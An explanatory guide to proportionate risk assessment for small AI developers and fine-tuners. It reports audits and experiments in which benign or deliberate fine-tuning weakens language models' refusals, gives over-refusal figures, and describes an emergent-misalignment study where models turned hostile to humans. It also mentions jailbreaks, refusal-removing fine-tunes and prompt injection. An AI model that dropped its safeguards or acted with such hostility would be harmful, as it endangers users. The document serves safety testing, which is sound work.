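# Proportionate Risk Assessment for Small AI Developers and Fine-Tuners

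## Who small developers are and what proportionate assessment means

In a proportionate risk assessment, the effort spent looking for an AI system's possible harms depends on the stakes and the developer's means. This matters most for small developers, who rarely train a large model from scratch and instead build on a base model that someone else trained. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the term "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another actor's model, either by training it further or by building software around it. The paper estimates that there are thousands of such developers, from individuals and academic researchers to startups and multinational corporations.

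### Three small developers

A three-person startup might sell a chatbot to pharmacies. Customers type questions about their medicines, and the startup's software sends each question through an API (application programming interface) to a large AI company's model and displays the answer. The startup writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each customer's question. It can also filter answers, keep logs and block abusive accounts. It cannot inspect the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine the answers, and it knows little about the training data. The AI company may also replace the model with a newer version, which would make the startup's earlier test results out of date.

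In *Fine-Tuning a Local LLaMA-3 Large Language Model*, Hou, Bert and colleagues (2024) at the university hospital in Erlangen, Germany, set out to build a model that drafts the letters in which cancer doctors report a patient's diagnosis and treatment. Sending patient records to an outside company raised privacy problems, so they downloaded Meta's Llama 3, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download, run and alter its parameters. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version on 14,479 of their department's own letters, with names and other private details left in. The team holds the weights, knows its own training data in full and works in the same building as its users, but it lacks comparable knowledge of the data Meta used to train the model.

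The third developer is a hobbyist who trains an open-weight model on role-play stories and uploads the result to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The base model is probably small and Chinese. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads of the leading open models, and that Alibaba's Qwen family was the base of 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations in February 2026. Derived models also have a sizable audience, since models made by supervised fine-tuning (training on example inputs and outputs) receive 21% of downloads in the data of *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Some models have been modified two or more times, so the hobbyist may be starting from another hobbyist's work. The documentation often doesn't help, as only 14% of the 159,000 Hugging Face models in an analysis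 cited by *When Models Meet Users* (2026) disclosed their training datasets.

| | Pharmacy startup | Hospital team | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No access | Can inspect and change them | Can inspect and change them, as can everyone who downloads the model |
| Training data | Sees almost none | Knows its own letters, not Meta's data | Knows the added stories, often nothing earlier |
| System prompt | Writes and enforces it | Controls the form of the input | Can suggest one, which any user can delete |
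| Users | Can log and block them | Knows them personally | Does not know who they are |

Williams and colleagues argue that a developer who holds a model's weights may be better placed to find and fix a problem than one who has fine-tuned a model through an API. But once something goes wrong, control over the running service matters as much. The pharmacy startup can change its system prompt in an afternoon, and every customer gets the new version. The hobbyist can delete the upload, but the copies already on other people's computers will keep working.

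### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller dataset, to change its behaviour or improve it at a task. For each example, the developer's software measures how far the model's prediction is from the desired text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this thousands of times. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and requires storing several extra numbers for each one. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

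LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of that cost. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of added ones. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. For a matrix $W$, LoRA computes

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor and only $A$ and $B$ change during training. If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, the rank, is small. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, the setting that the Erlangen team used, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 262,000, or 1.6% as many.

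The team used QLoRA, a variant that also stores the frozen weights at lower precision. Training took around 58 hours on two 48-gigabyte graphics cards and used less than half of their memory. A small firm can afford this. Williams and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Davidson and others, estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training.

Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA, when set up well, learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It falls behind when the dataset exceeds what the added weights can store, or when the developer applies it only to the model's attention matrices, the part that relates words to one another. In some settings it also performs less well with large batches, where the model processes many examples together before each adjustment. But equal scores on the training task do not make the two methods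 interchangeable. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that they leave very different mathematical structures in the matrices they change. A developer therefore has no strong reason to assume that a safety result for one kind of fine-tune holds for the other.

Describing the base weights as "frozen" can also mislead people. Those weights don't change, but the model now uses the sum of the old and new weights to produce every answer, so its behaviour can shift in ways the developer never intended. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data is harmless.

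### What a risk assessment consists of

In a risk assessment, a developer identifies what harm a system could do, estimates how likely and how severe that harm is, and decides what to do about it. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a voluntary framework, starts with scoping, in which the developer considers what the system is for, who will use it and where, what data went into it, and what misuse is foreseeable. The developer also sets thresholds in advance for what counts as low, medium or high severity and likelihood. A firm that cannot study every system in depth can screen each new one with a short questionnaire and examine closely only those that show signs of high risk.

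One entry for the pharmacy chatbot might be that it tells a customer two drugs are safe together when they are not. The severity is high, since the customer could end up in hospital. To estimate the likelihood, suppose the startup asks the chatbot about 200 drug pairs for which a pharmacist knows the answer, and it wrongly approves six, an error rate of 3%. With 1,000 similar questions a month, that would be about 30 dangerous answers a month. To complete the assessment, the startup must then decide what to do, such as block these questions, route them to a pharmacist, or not launch.

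The Erlangen team's evaluation shows what a developer can test on a small budget. Five physicians rated ten generated letters on four-point scales for correctness, completeness, local style and practical benefit. The lowest correctness score meant serious errors that risked a wrong clinical decision. Practical benefit averaged 3.44, and the team concluded that the letters are useful if a physician reviews and corrects them. This is sensible work by people who know the task, but ten letters is a small sample. A fault that affects one letter in ten would be absent from about a third of samples that size. The training letters also contained real patients' names and diagnoses, but none of the four scales directly measures whether the model repeats them in somebody else's letter.

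### Proportionate to size or proportionate to risk

People use "proportionate" in two senses. It can mean that a developer's duties should depend on its size, so that a firm of three people should not have to do what a company of 10,000 does. It can also mean that duties should increase with the danger, regardless of who creates it. *A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance* traces the second sense through the preparatory texts of the EU's AI Act. For instance, the European Commission's white paper on AI proposed limiting legal requirements to high-risk applications to keep regulation focused and proportionate.

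The OECD combines both senses of proportionality in one sentence. It expects small and medium-sized firms to carry out due diligence like any other firm, but to an extent proportionate to their size, their involvement in the harm and the severity of the harm. This works well enough for a small firm with a harmless product or a large firm with a dangerous one, because all the factors call for a similar level of diligence. But it gives no clear answer where one is most needed, for a small firm with a dangerous product.

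One such firm is Medvi, an American online seller of weight-loss drugs. Mediaweek's *AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales* recounts how its founder, Matthew Gallagher, began with $20,000 and a handful of AI tools that wrote the code and ran customer service, then hired his brother as the second member of staff. Outside contractors did much of the remaining work. The company closed 2025 with $401 million in sales. According to The Decoder's *Telehealth startup Medvi generated billions in revenue with AI-powered fake advertising*, it apparently also used AI to make fake doctor profiles, fabricated videos and before-and-after pictures. Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had already sent the firm a warning. On its website, Medvi disclaims any guarantee that its AI-generated material is accurate.

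A safety test of the underlying models would probably have missed most of this, since the alleged harm came from how people chose to use ordinary tools. But the case shows that a company with few staff can reach many people. Legal size classes usually also limit turnover or balance sheet, which may exclude a firm with sales like Medvi's from the small category but will not exclude a hobbyist with no staff or revenue, who may still have 100,000 downloads.

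It is less certain how much danger small modifiers create in practice. Williams and colleagues write that a modification can remove a model's safeguards or make it more capable. They cite findings that most of the cheap enhancements studied raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. But they found verifiable cases of concrete harm "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a specific modification caused an injury. The scarcity of verified cases is a reason to avoid imposing heavy duties on everyone, but it does not justify using a developer's size as a proxy for risk.

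### The three-part test

EU law gives a more exact account of proportionality, a principle it requires regulators to follow. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) turns the principle into a test for evaluations, the experiments that supply evidence for a risk assessment. Under this test, an evaluation a regulator requires must be suitable, necessary and balanced.

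A suitable evaluation provides at least a minimum of information about the risk in question. Mougan and colleagues judge this by four criteria. The evaluation should be realistic, meaning that it reflects actual conditions of use, and specific to the risk. It should be sensitive enough to detect real differences between models, which is impossible if every model passes. It should also be rigorous, with valid and repeatable measurements.

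An evaluation is unnecessary if a less burdensome one would reveal at least as much. An evaluation must also be balanced, meaning that its burden must not clearly outweigh the value of what it reveals. Burden includes money, computing time, staff hours and intrusion, such as having to open up sensitive parts of a model or interrupt a service.

Mougan and colleagues draw this as a graph of effectiveness against burden. Each version of a test is a point, and a larger sample or better tools move the test along its curve. An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome one is equally effective, and the necessary evaluations form the graph's frontier. Suppose that test A takes one day and finds half of a chatbot's dangerous faults, test B takes three days and also finds half, and test C takes ten days and finds 80%. B is unnecessary because A is equally effective and takes less time. A and C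 are both on the frontier, and if both clear the minimum, choosing between them is the balancing step. Real evaluations are harder to rank, because one may reveal more about realism and another more about rare faults, and Mougan and colleagues concede that some of the weighing requires judgment.

Their worked example concerns a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval costs little to set up or run. It gives the model the code segments in which testers have planted flaws and lets it try repeatedly in a simple loop. CyberGym appears to be the most expensive of the three methods they compare, but it covers a larger and more varied set of flaws and comes much closer to testing the whole task of discovery and exploitation. Both can count as suitable for this scenario, and each is necessary at its own level of effectiveness because the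 other does not achieve the same result at a lower cost.

The balancing step then depends on the result of the cheap test. If a model clearly fails even when testers point it to the right code, it is unlikely to succeed in the real world, so the assessment can stop there. A pass is only weak evidence of real-world ability, because the test removed much of the difficulty. Mougan and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the cheap test and moving to more expensive ones if the result is inconclusive or other signs of risk appear.

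The *Science* paper is about providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which EU law requires to evaluate systemic risks. A pharmacy startup has no such duty and no use for a cybersecurity benchmark like CyberGym. But the paper's approach of running cheap tests first, running expensive ones when there is a reason, and not paying more for the same information still applies to the startup. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) notes that the views in the paper are the authors' own.

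A model's failure on the cheap cyber test is reassuring because the test measures a dangerous ability. But small developers more often measure whether safeguards hold, for example by sending 100 harmful requests and counting refusals. A cheap test of this kind is far more reliable for finding a problem than for ruling one out. An afternoon of testing can show that a model complies with crude requests, but even if it refuses them all, it may still comply with a cleverer one.

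The test also helps with the conflict between size and risk. Mougan and colleagues say that the balancing step should weigh burden relative to the provider's size and capacity. On that reading, a small firm may choose a cheaper evaluation from among the suitable ones, but it cannot use its size to defend one that reveals almost nothing about the risk. They also consider how the provider releases the model and whether it created its own constraints, so a developer that had no time to test because of a launch date it set itself would have a weaker excuse.

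Some small developers cannot afford any suitable evaluation. The OECD encourages small firms to pool resources through industry initiatives, and Williams and colleagues propose that the makers of base models take on part of the burden. A developer can also reduce the risk until a test it can afford is enough. The pharmacy startup can take drug interactions out of the chatbot, and the Erlangen physicians can correct every letter before it leaves the hospital. The hobbyist has to decide how to reduce the risk before uploading the model.

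## Safety audits of fine-tuned models found on Hugging Face

The companies that release open-weight chat models usually train them to refuse harmful requests and test how well that training worked. Since 2023, researchers have found that fine-tuning often weakens these refusals. A fine-tuner with little money may want to rely on the company's tests instead of running new ones, but that is reasonable only if fine-tuning left the refusals intact.

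In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of everyday requests and helpful answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly. Both models complied with more harmful requests afterwards, although nobody had intended the training to make them less safe.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models, including GPT-4o, to write code with security holes without telling the user. The models then also gave dangerous advice and expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code. A tester who only sends harmful requests and counts refusals could miss this, because the bad answers came in reply to harmless questions.

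In both studies the researchers chose the training data themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, audited a set of public models that other people had fine-tuned and uploaded to Hugging Face.

### How Han and Takahashi chose and tested the models

Han and Takahashi began with a January 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face and ranked base models of 1 to 2 billion parameters by how many derivatives each had. They collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters from the top four families. A keyword filter kept the 1,298 whose model cards used terms related to fine-tuning or safety. A language model then checked whether each card stated the task, the training method, the dataset and any safety measures. Han and Takahashi read the best-documented cards and picked a varied set of models by hand, including some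 whose makers had deliberately removed refusals or trained on harmful data.

The final sample has 14 checkpoints (saved sets of weights) from two model families, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Only 11 are other people's fine-tunes. Two are the official chat models, used for comparison, and one is the raw version of Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta trained to predict text but not to act as a chat assistant. Meta publishes the chat version separately as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

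This selection favours well-documented models, and a hobbyist's upload with an empty card had almost no chance of being included. Han and Takahashi therefore warn against reading their averages as rates for Hugging Face as a whole. It is hard to tell which way the selection biases the results, because people who write careful model cards may also train more carefully, but the hand-picked set also contains several models that are unsafe by design.

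The audit used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts, which Han and Takahashi grouped into four axes:

- **Harmful compliance** (five benchmarks): whether the model helps with harmful requests, including ones that use jailbreaks, tricks meant to get around refusals.
- **Cyber misuse** (five benchmarks): whether it helps with attacks on computers or runs risky code.
- **Over-refusal** (three benchmarks): whether it refuses harmless requests that look suspicious. One prompt asks for the date of birth of Pikachu, a cartoon character, which resembles a request for private information.
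- **General ability** (two benchmarks): whether it answers knowledge and reasoning questions correctly.

Every score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. For harmful compliance, for instance, the score on a benchmark is

$$S = 100 \times (1 - \text{share of harmful prompts the model complies with})$$

and the axis score is the plain average over its benchmarks. About 60% of the prompts went into building the safety patch described below, so the scores come from the other 40%. Three judge models voted on each answer, and since all three agreed on only 22% of the answers in one large batch, differences of a point or two mean little.

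The two chat models were not very safe even before fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned version that kept all of the original's safety would still not be very safe. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 55.8 on harmful compliance, meaning it complied with about 44% of the harmful prompts. It also refused about 73% of the harmless ones. The tests used a system prompt that explicitly tells the model to refuse unsafe requests, and anyone who downloads a model can leave that prompt out.

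### What the audit found

The table gives each model's change in points from the official chat model in its family. A minus sign means the model did worse, so a minus under "over-refusal" means it refused more harmless requests.

| Model | Purpose | Harmful compliance | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B family** | | | | | |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step instructions | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
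| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| CyberXP | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| code-instruct | Writing code | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| Aegis | Content safety | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
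| Raw Llama-3.2-1B | None (not a fine-tune) | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B family** | | | | | |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using software tools | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |
| DynaGuard | Spotting rule violations | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| hh_harmful | Training on harmful data | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |

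For the Llama family, Han and Takahashi report a mean loss of 4.9 points on harmful compliance. They deliberately counted the raw model as a fine-tune to see whether their patch would help it too, but its low score reflects only the lack of Meta's chat and safety training. Without the raw model, the mean loss for the seven actual fine-tunes is 3.1 points, ranging from a gain of 6.2 for Vikhr to a loss of 14.2 for Aegis.

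Even 3.1 probably overstates the effect of fine-tuning. Han and Takahashi also measured how much one of the middle weight matrices in each model differed from the Instruct version. The difference was between 0.9% and 3.8% for five of the fine-tunes. For Aegis and code-instruct it was 18.3%, the same as for the raw model, which suggests that their makers started from the raw version. The Aegis model card, *Llama 3.2 1B Aegis SFT DPO*, confirms this and lists 500 training samples. Featherless' hosting page for the other model, *llama-3.2-1b-code-instruct* (2025), also lists the raw version as the starting point.

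Aegis therefore had no chat-model refusals for fine-tuning to remove. Its maker tried to teach safety to a raw model with 500 examples and gained only about 3 of the 17.5 points that separate the raw model from Instruct. The five fine-tunes that appear to start from Instruct lost 0.9 points on average but gained 5.6 on cyber misuse. With only five models, these averages could easily have come out differently, and individual results ranged from a gain of 6.2 to a loss of 5.7. Still, the biggest loss in the Llama group seems to come from the choice of starting model. A fine-tuner can avoid that mistake by checking which version they downloaded.

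The Qwen fine-tunes improved on harmful compliance by an average of 0.7 points, but this average combines a loss of 13.5 points for Sushi-Coder with a gain of 18.5 for Qwen3-1.7B-FC. That gain is less impressive because Qwen3-1.7B-FC also refused far more harmless requests, and a useless model that refuses nearly everything would score well on harmful compliance. Every Qwen fine-tune got worse on over-refusal, by 20.1 points on average.

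A model's stated purpose was a poor predictor of its results. Aegis, which focuses on content safety, did worst of the Llama fine-tunes, while the model whose maker had tried to remove its refusals lost only 1.9 points. In the Qwen family, a programming model lost five times as much as one trained on harmful data. Han and Takahashi conclude that safety notes on model cards are of little use for predicting how a model will score.

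The researchers also looked for a way to avoid testing. Earlier research had found that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds roughly to a direction in its internal activity, so they compared this direction in each fine-tune with the one in the official chat model. The similarity was only weakly correlated with the overall loss (rank correlation of −0.23 across 12 models). Sushi-Coder had the largest overall loss in its family, even though its direction was almost unchanged (similarity of 0.97 out of 1). Comparing weights can show where a model came from, but it can't replace behavioral testing.

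### Harmless training in nine languages

Public fine-tunes differ in data, method and starting model, so it is hard to say what caused any one result. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, ran a more controlled experiment. They wrote 1,000 harmless English training examples with the help of a language model, checked that none touched on safety topics, and had the set translated into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then used LoRA to fine-tune six chat models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

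The researchers produced 324 fine-tunes by training every model in every language with three random seeds and for two lengths of time. They tested these along with the six original models and 27 extra runs at a gentler setting, for a total of 357 models. The main test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, which they gave to each model in English and in the language of its training data. Native speakers had checked the translations.

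The results below are the percentages of harmful requests that three of the smaller models complied with when tested in English.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Fine-tuning on the same harmless content more than doubled compliance with harmful requests in Gemma, raised it slightly or considerably in Llama, and lowered it in Qwen. Qwen also became less likely to answer harmless requests, so its drop in compliance doesn't indicate better safety. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that this very small model was breaking down.

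The results also depend on the language of the test. Training Llama-3.2-1B on Hindi data raised its compliance with harmful requests from 34.5% to 50.5% in English but lowered it from 23.0% to 13.7% in Hindi. The larger Gemma-3-4B hardly changed when both the training and the test were in English. But when Hawkins and colleagues trained it on Portuguese data and tested it in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests as before, an increase that a developer testing only in English would have missed.

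The developer could not have guessed this from the model's general ability either. Hawkins and colleagues compared changes in harmful compliance with changes in scores on a short version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In Gemma-3-1B, ability and compliance rose together. In Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose while ability fell, and in other models compliance mostly fell while ability held steady or improved. A fine-tuner therefore can't tell whether a model's refusals have changed by checking that it still does its job well.

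The main runs used an aggressive training setting, with the scaling factor $\gamma$ in the LoRA formula set to 8. With $\gamma$ at 2, fine-tuning on English data still raised Gemma-3-1B's compliance from 30.2% to 44.1%, but Llama-3.2-1B's barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.0%. The size of the effect therefore depends partly on settings that many fine-tuners copy from a tutorial. In a smaller check on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, also with $\gamma$ at 2, compliance in English again rose for Llama and fell for Qwen.

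### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

One explanation, which Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argued for in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If an answer begins with "I can't help with that", the rest will almost certainly be a refusal, and if it begins with the first step of a recipe, the rest will probably be the recipe. Answers in ordinary fine-tuning data start with what the user asked for, so the data can undo the effect of safety training even if it contains nothing harmful.

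Another explanation is that the new data resembles the data from the original safety training. Han and Takahashi cite Hsiung and colleagues, who found that guardrails weaken more when the two sets are similar in the model's internal representations. Small fine-tuners usually can't check for this similarity, because companies rarely publish their safety data.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, tested whether a fine-tuned model stops recognising harmful requests or recognises them and answers anyway. They recorded the internal activity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after harmless fine-tuning. They derived a measure of how strongly the model recognises harm from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and a measure of its tendency to comply from the difference between compliant answers and refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful and harmless prompts were still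 easy to tell apart in the model's activity, and the measure of harm recognition had hardly changed. The tendency to comply had risen much more. Zhang and colleagues also found that open-ended questions in the training data, which tended to have longer answers, were more likely to weaken the model's safety. They cite other recent studies in which common toxicity filters failed to catch the training examples that cause this effect. Developers who clean their training data with such a filter therefore still need to test the model.

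If greater compliance is the cause, the riskiest harmless data should be data that trains a model to refuse less. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three recent Llama and Qwen models. A judge model rated their answers to AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). After training on ordinary harmless data, the models' average scores stayed between 1.00 and 1.13. The averages rose to between 2.08 and 2.82 when the models were instead trained to answer harmless requests that they had tended to refuse. A content filter had flagged none of that training data.

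A small firm might do something similar to fix a chatbot that keeps refusing innocent questions about medicines. It could collect those questions, write good answers and fine-tune on them. The experiment used data designed to have a strong effect, so an ordinary fix may do much less damage. But a firm that fine-tunes a model to refuse less should expect its refusals to weaken elsewhere too, and test for that.

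The low scores for ordinary data agree with what Hawkins and colleagues found when they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on English data at the gentler setting. They are harder to reconcile with *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which Qwen3-8B's safety score fell from about 5 to below 1 after training on 5,000 ordinary examples from Dolly. The two teams used different models, data and measures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Nobody can yet tell a fine-tuner which result to expect.

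The Qwen3-8B experiment also shows how safety can decline during training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues identified the direction in which training on harmful data moves a model's weights, then tracked how far harmless training moved them in the same direction. The weights moved quickly at first, while the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The score collapsed later, when the weights were moving more slowly. A fine-tuner who gets a good safety result halfway through training therefore can't assume that it still holds after further training.

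### How much a safety patch repairs

Companies can repair weakened refusals with more safety training, but few small developers have the data or the expertise. Han and Takahashi propose a cheaper repair that involves no training. They run several thousand harmful and harmless prompts through the official chat model and record its internal state at the end of each prompt. They average the states for each group, subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $v$, which they use to change the weight matrices $W$ that write into the model's internal state:

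$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top} W)$$

The term $v^{\top}W$ picks out the part of the matrix's output that lies along $v$, and $\lambda$ sets how much of it to add back. In the main version for the small models, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and each layer has its own $v$. In the official chat model, this would make the output along $v$ 20% stronger, so a harmful prompt would produce a stronger internal signal. The patch has the form of a rank-1 LoRA adapter, so it is easy to attach and remove. Finding the directions takes one or two minutes on a single older graphics card, and the same patch can be used for every fine-tune in the family.

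The table gives the average change in points after patching. The Llama-3.2-1B row again includes the raw model. The last two rows come from smaller trials on larger models, with $\lambda$ at 0.4.

| Family | Harmful compliance | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4 models) | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
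| Llama-3.1-8B (4 models) | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4 models) | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

In the small Llama family, the patch more than reversed the average loss on harmful compliance, leaving the models slightly better than Instruct. Averaged over all four axes, it closed about 55% of the gap. In the small Qwen models, it improved misuse scores, which had hardly declined, but made over-refusal, their main problem, slightly worse. In the 27-billion-parameter family, the side effects cancelled out the benefits.

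The patch again failed on some models, which the averages don't show. Vikhr, CyberXP and code-instruct got worse overall after patching, and Sushi-Coder, which needed the most help in its family, improved by only 0.1 points. The choice of harmless prompts caused some of these problems. When Han and Takahashi used ordinary Alpaca instructions instead, Vikhr went from an overall loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.5. An older method called RESTA, which adds a larger set of safety weights, matched the patch's overall gain on the Llama models. RESTA improved less on harmful compliance (5.9 points) but slightly reduced over-refusal.

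The gains also may not carry over to real use. The prompts used to produce the patch and to test it come from the same benchmarks, and the test included no attacker who adapts to the patched model. For two of the judge models, the gain on harmful compliance in the small Llama family disappears when that model does the scoring alone. Han and Takahashi recommend testing a model with and without the patch before any release where safety matters, and they regard attaching it untested as a stopgap for low-stakes uses. The patch may let a small developer avoid retraining, but the developer would still need to test the patched model.

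### What a fine-tuner can inherit and what needs a new test

The original developer's assessment is still useful as a list of what to look for. If the official chat model complies with 44% of harmful prompts, a fine-tuner should assume that the fine-tune does too until a test shows otherwise. Relying on the original model's good results is riskier, because a fine-tuner who wrongly assumes a strength may release a dangerous model, whereas wrongly assuming a weakness wastes some effort.

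Findings about what a model cannot do probably carry over to fine-tuned versions better than findings about what it refuses to do. General ability fell in all 11 fine-tunes that Han and Takahashi tested. This evidence is weak, because Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored only 16.9 out of 100 on general ability before fine-tuning. It also doesn't cover fine-tuning meant to teach a new skill. If the original developer found that a model could not help with cyberattacks, that finding may still apply to a version trained to write recipes, but not to one trained on hacking manuals.

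A base model's refusal rate does not reliably carry over to its fine-tunes. Some fine-tunes lost almost nothing and others lost 14 points, and neither the model card, the model's general ability nor its internal refusal direction reliably showed which ones had lost more. The fine-tuner needs to measure refusals again on the finished model, in each language its users will write in, and again after any further training. The test should include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would score well. Asking the model some ordinary open-ended questions and reading the answers is also worthwhile, since a count of refusals would not detect the behaviour that Betley and colleagues found.

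How much of this a developer needs depends on who will use the model. The hospital team in Erlangen fine-tuned Llama 3 on German letters, and German was not among the nine languages that Hawkins and colleagues tested. But the team's users are physicians who want a draft letter, so a wrong diagnosis is a much bigger danger than a request for bomb-making instructions. The hobbyist who uploads a role-play model doesn't know who will download it, and should spend most of the testing time on refusals. In either case, the developer should also run the same prompts through the original model, with the same settings, to see which failures came from the fine-tuning.

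## Testing one fine-tuned model on a small budget

Suppose two people have fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to draft letters for a clinic. After an appointment, a nurse types short notes, the model turns them into a letter to the patient, and the nurse checks and signs it. The clinic sends about 500 letters a month. The pair trained the model on 6,000 of the clinic's old letters after removing names and dates of birth. They now have a week and one rented GPU to find out whether the model is safe enough to use. The clinic and its results are fictional, but the tools, prices and published experiments are real.

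### Listing harms and setting limits

The pair spend Monday morning with a nurse, listing what could go wrong. A letter could state the wrong dose or test result. It could contain another patient's details, if any were left in the training letters. The model could refuse to write a legitimate letter, such as one about an overdose. Staff could also use it to write something harmful, such as a threatening letter or a false sick note.

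Developers then set the highest acceptable rate for each harm, because no regulator has done so. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) reviewed AI regulation in the EU, China and the United States and found that no major framework gives a numerical limit on failure rates. Aviation standards allow a function such as flight control to fail at most once in a billion hours. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set comparable limits for AI.

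The pair set three limits. At most one letter a month may reach a patient with a wrong medical detail. No letter in the test may contain another patient's details. The fine-tuned model must not be clearly worse than the base model at refusing harmful requests or at answering harmless ones. They write the limits down before testing, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose ones the model already meets.

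### Choosing prompts and tools

The pair use public prompts to save time and to compare their results with other people's. They take the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and, to measure over-refusal, 250 harmless requests from XSTest. They add 20 ordinary open-ended questions to look for broad misbehaviour that a count of refusals would miss.

None of these prompts looks much like a nurse's notes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two popular benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions that people had typed into chatbots. The benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 for similarity to one another and less than 0.06 to the users' questions. Those questions came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, but they can't show how a letter-writing model handles letters.

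The pair therefore spend most of Monday and Tuesday writing notes for 300 fictional patients. They build in traps that the nurse has seen catch people out: two drugs with similar names, a dose that changed halfway through treatment, a test result that hasn't arrived yet. The notes contain no real patient data, so the pair can safely send them to a rented machine.

Free software can do most of the mechanical work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* sends prompts to a model and can have a judge model grade the answers. It offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations, many of them in the institute's *Inspect Evals* (2026), a library that the London nonprofit Generality Labs now maintains. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* has more than 190 probes. Each probe sends prompts designed to cause one kind of failure, and detectors check the answers.

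The pair choose garak's probes for data leakage and prompt injection, because running every probe would produce a long report that is mostly irrelevant to a clinic. Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions hidden in text that it should only process, such as a patient's email that a nurse has pasted into the notes.

### Running both models

An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision, so the base model, the fine-tuned model and a judge of the same size all fit on an A100, an older data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists the A100 at $2.09 an hour. Thunder Compute (2026), which rents GPUs itself, compared 13 providers in November and found prices from $0.95 to $5.03. Smaller cards that can hold one model at a time start at $0.27 an hour on Runpod.

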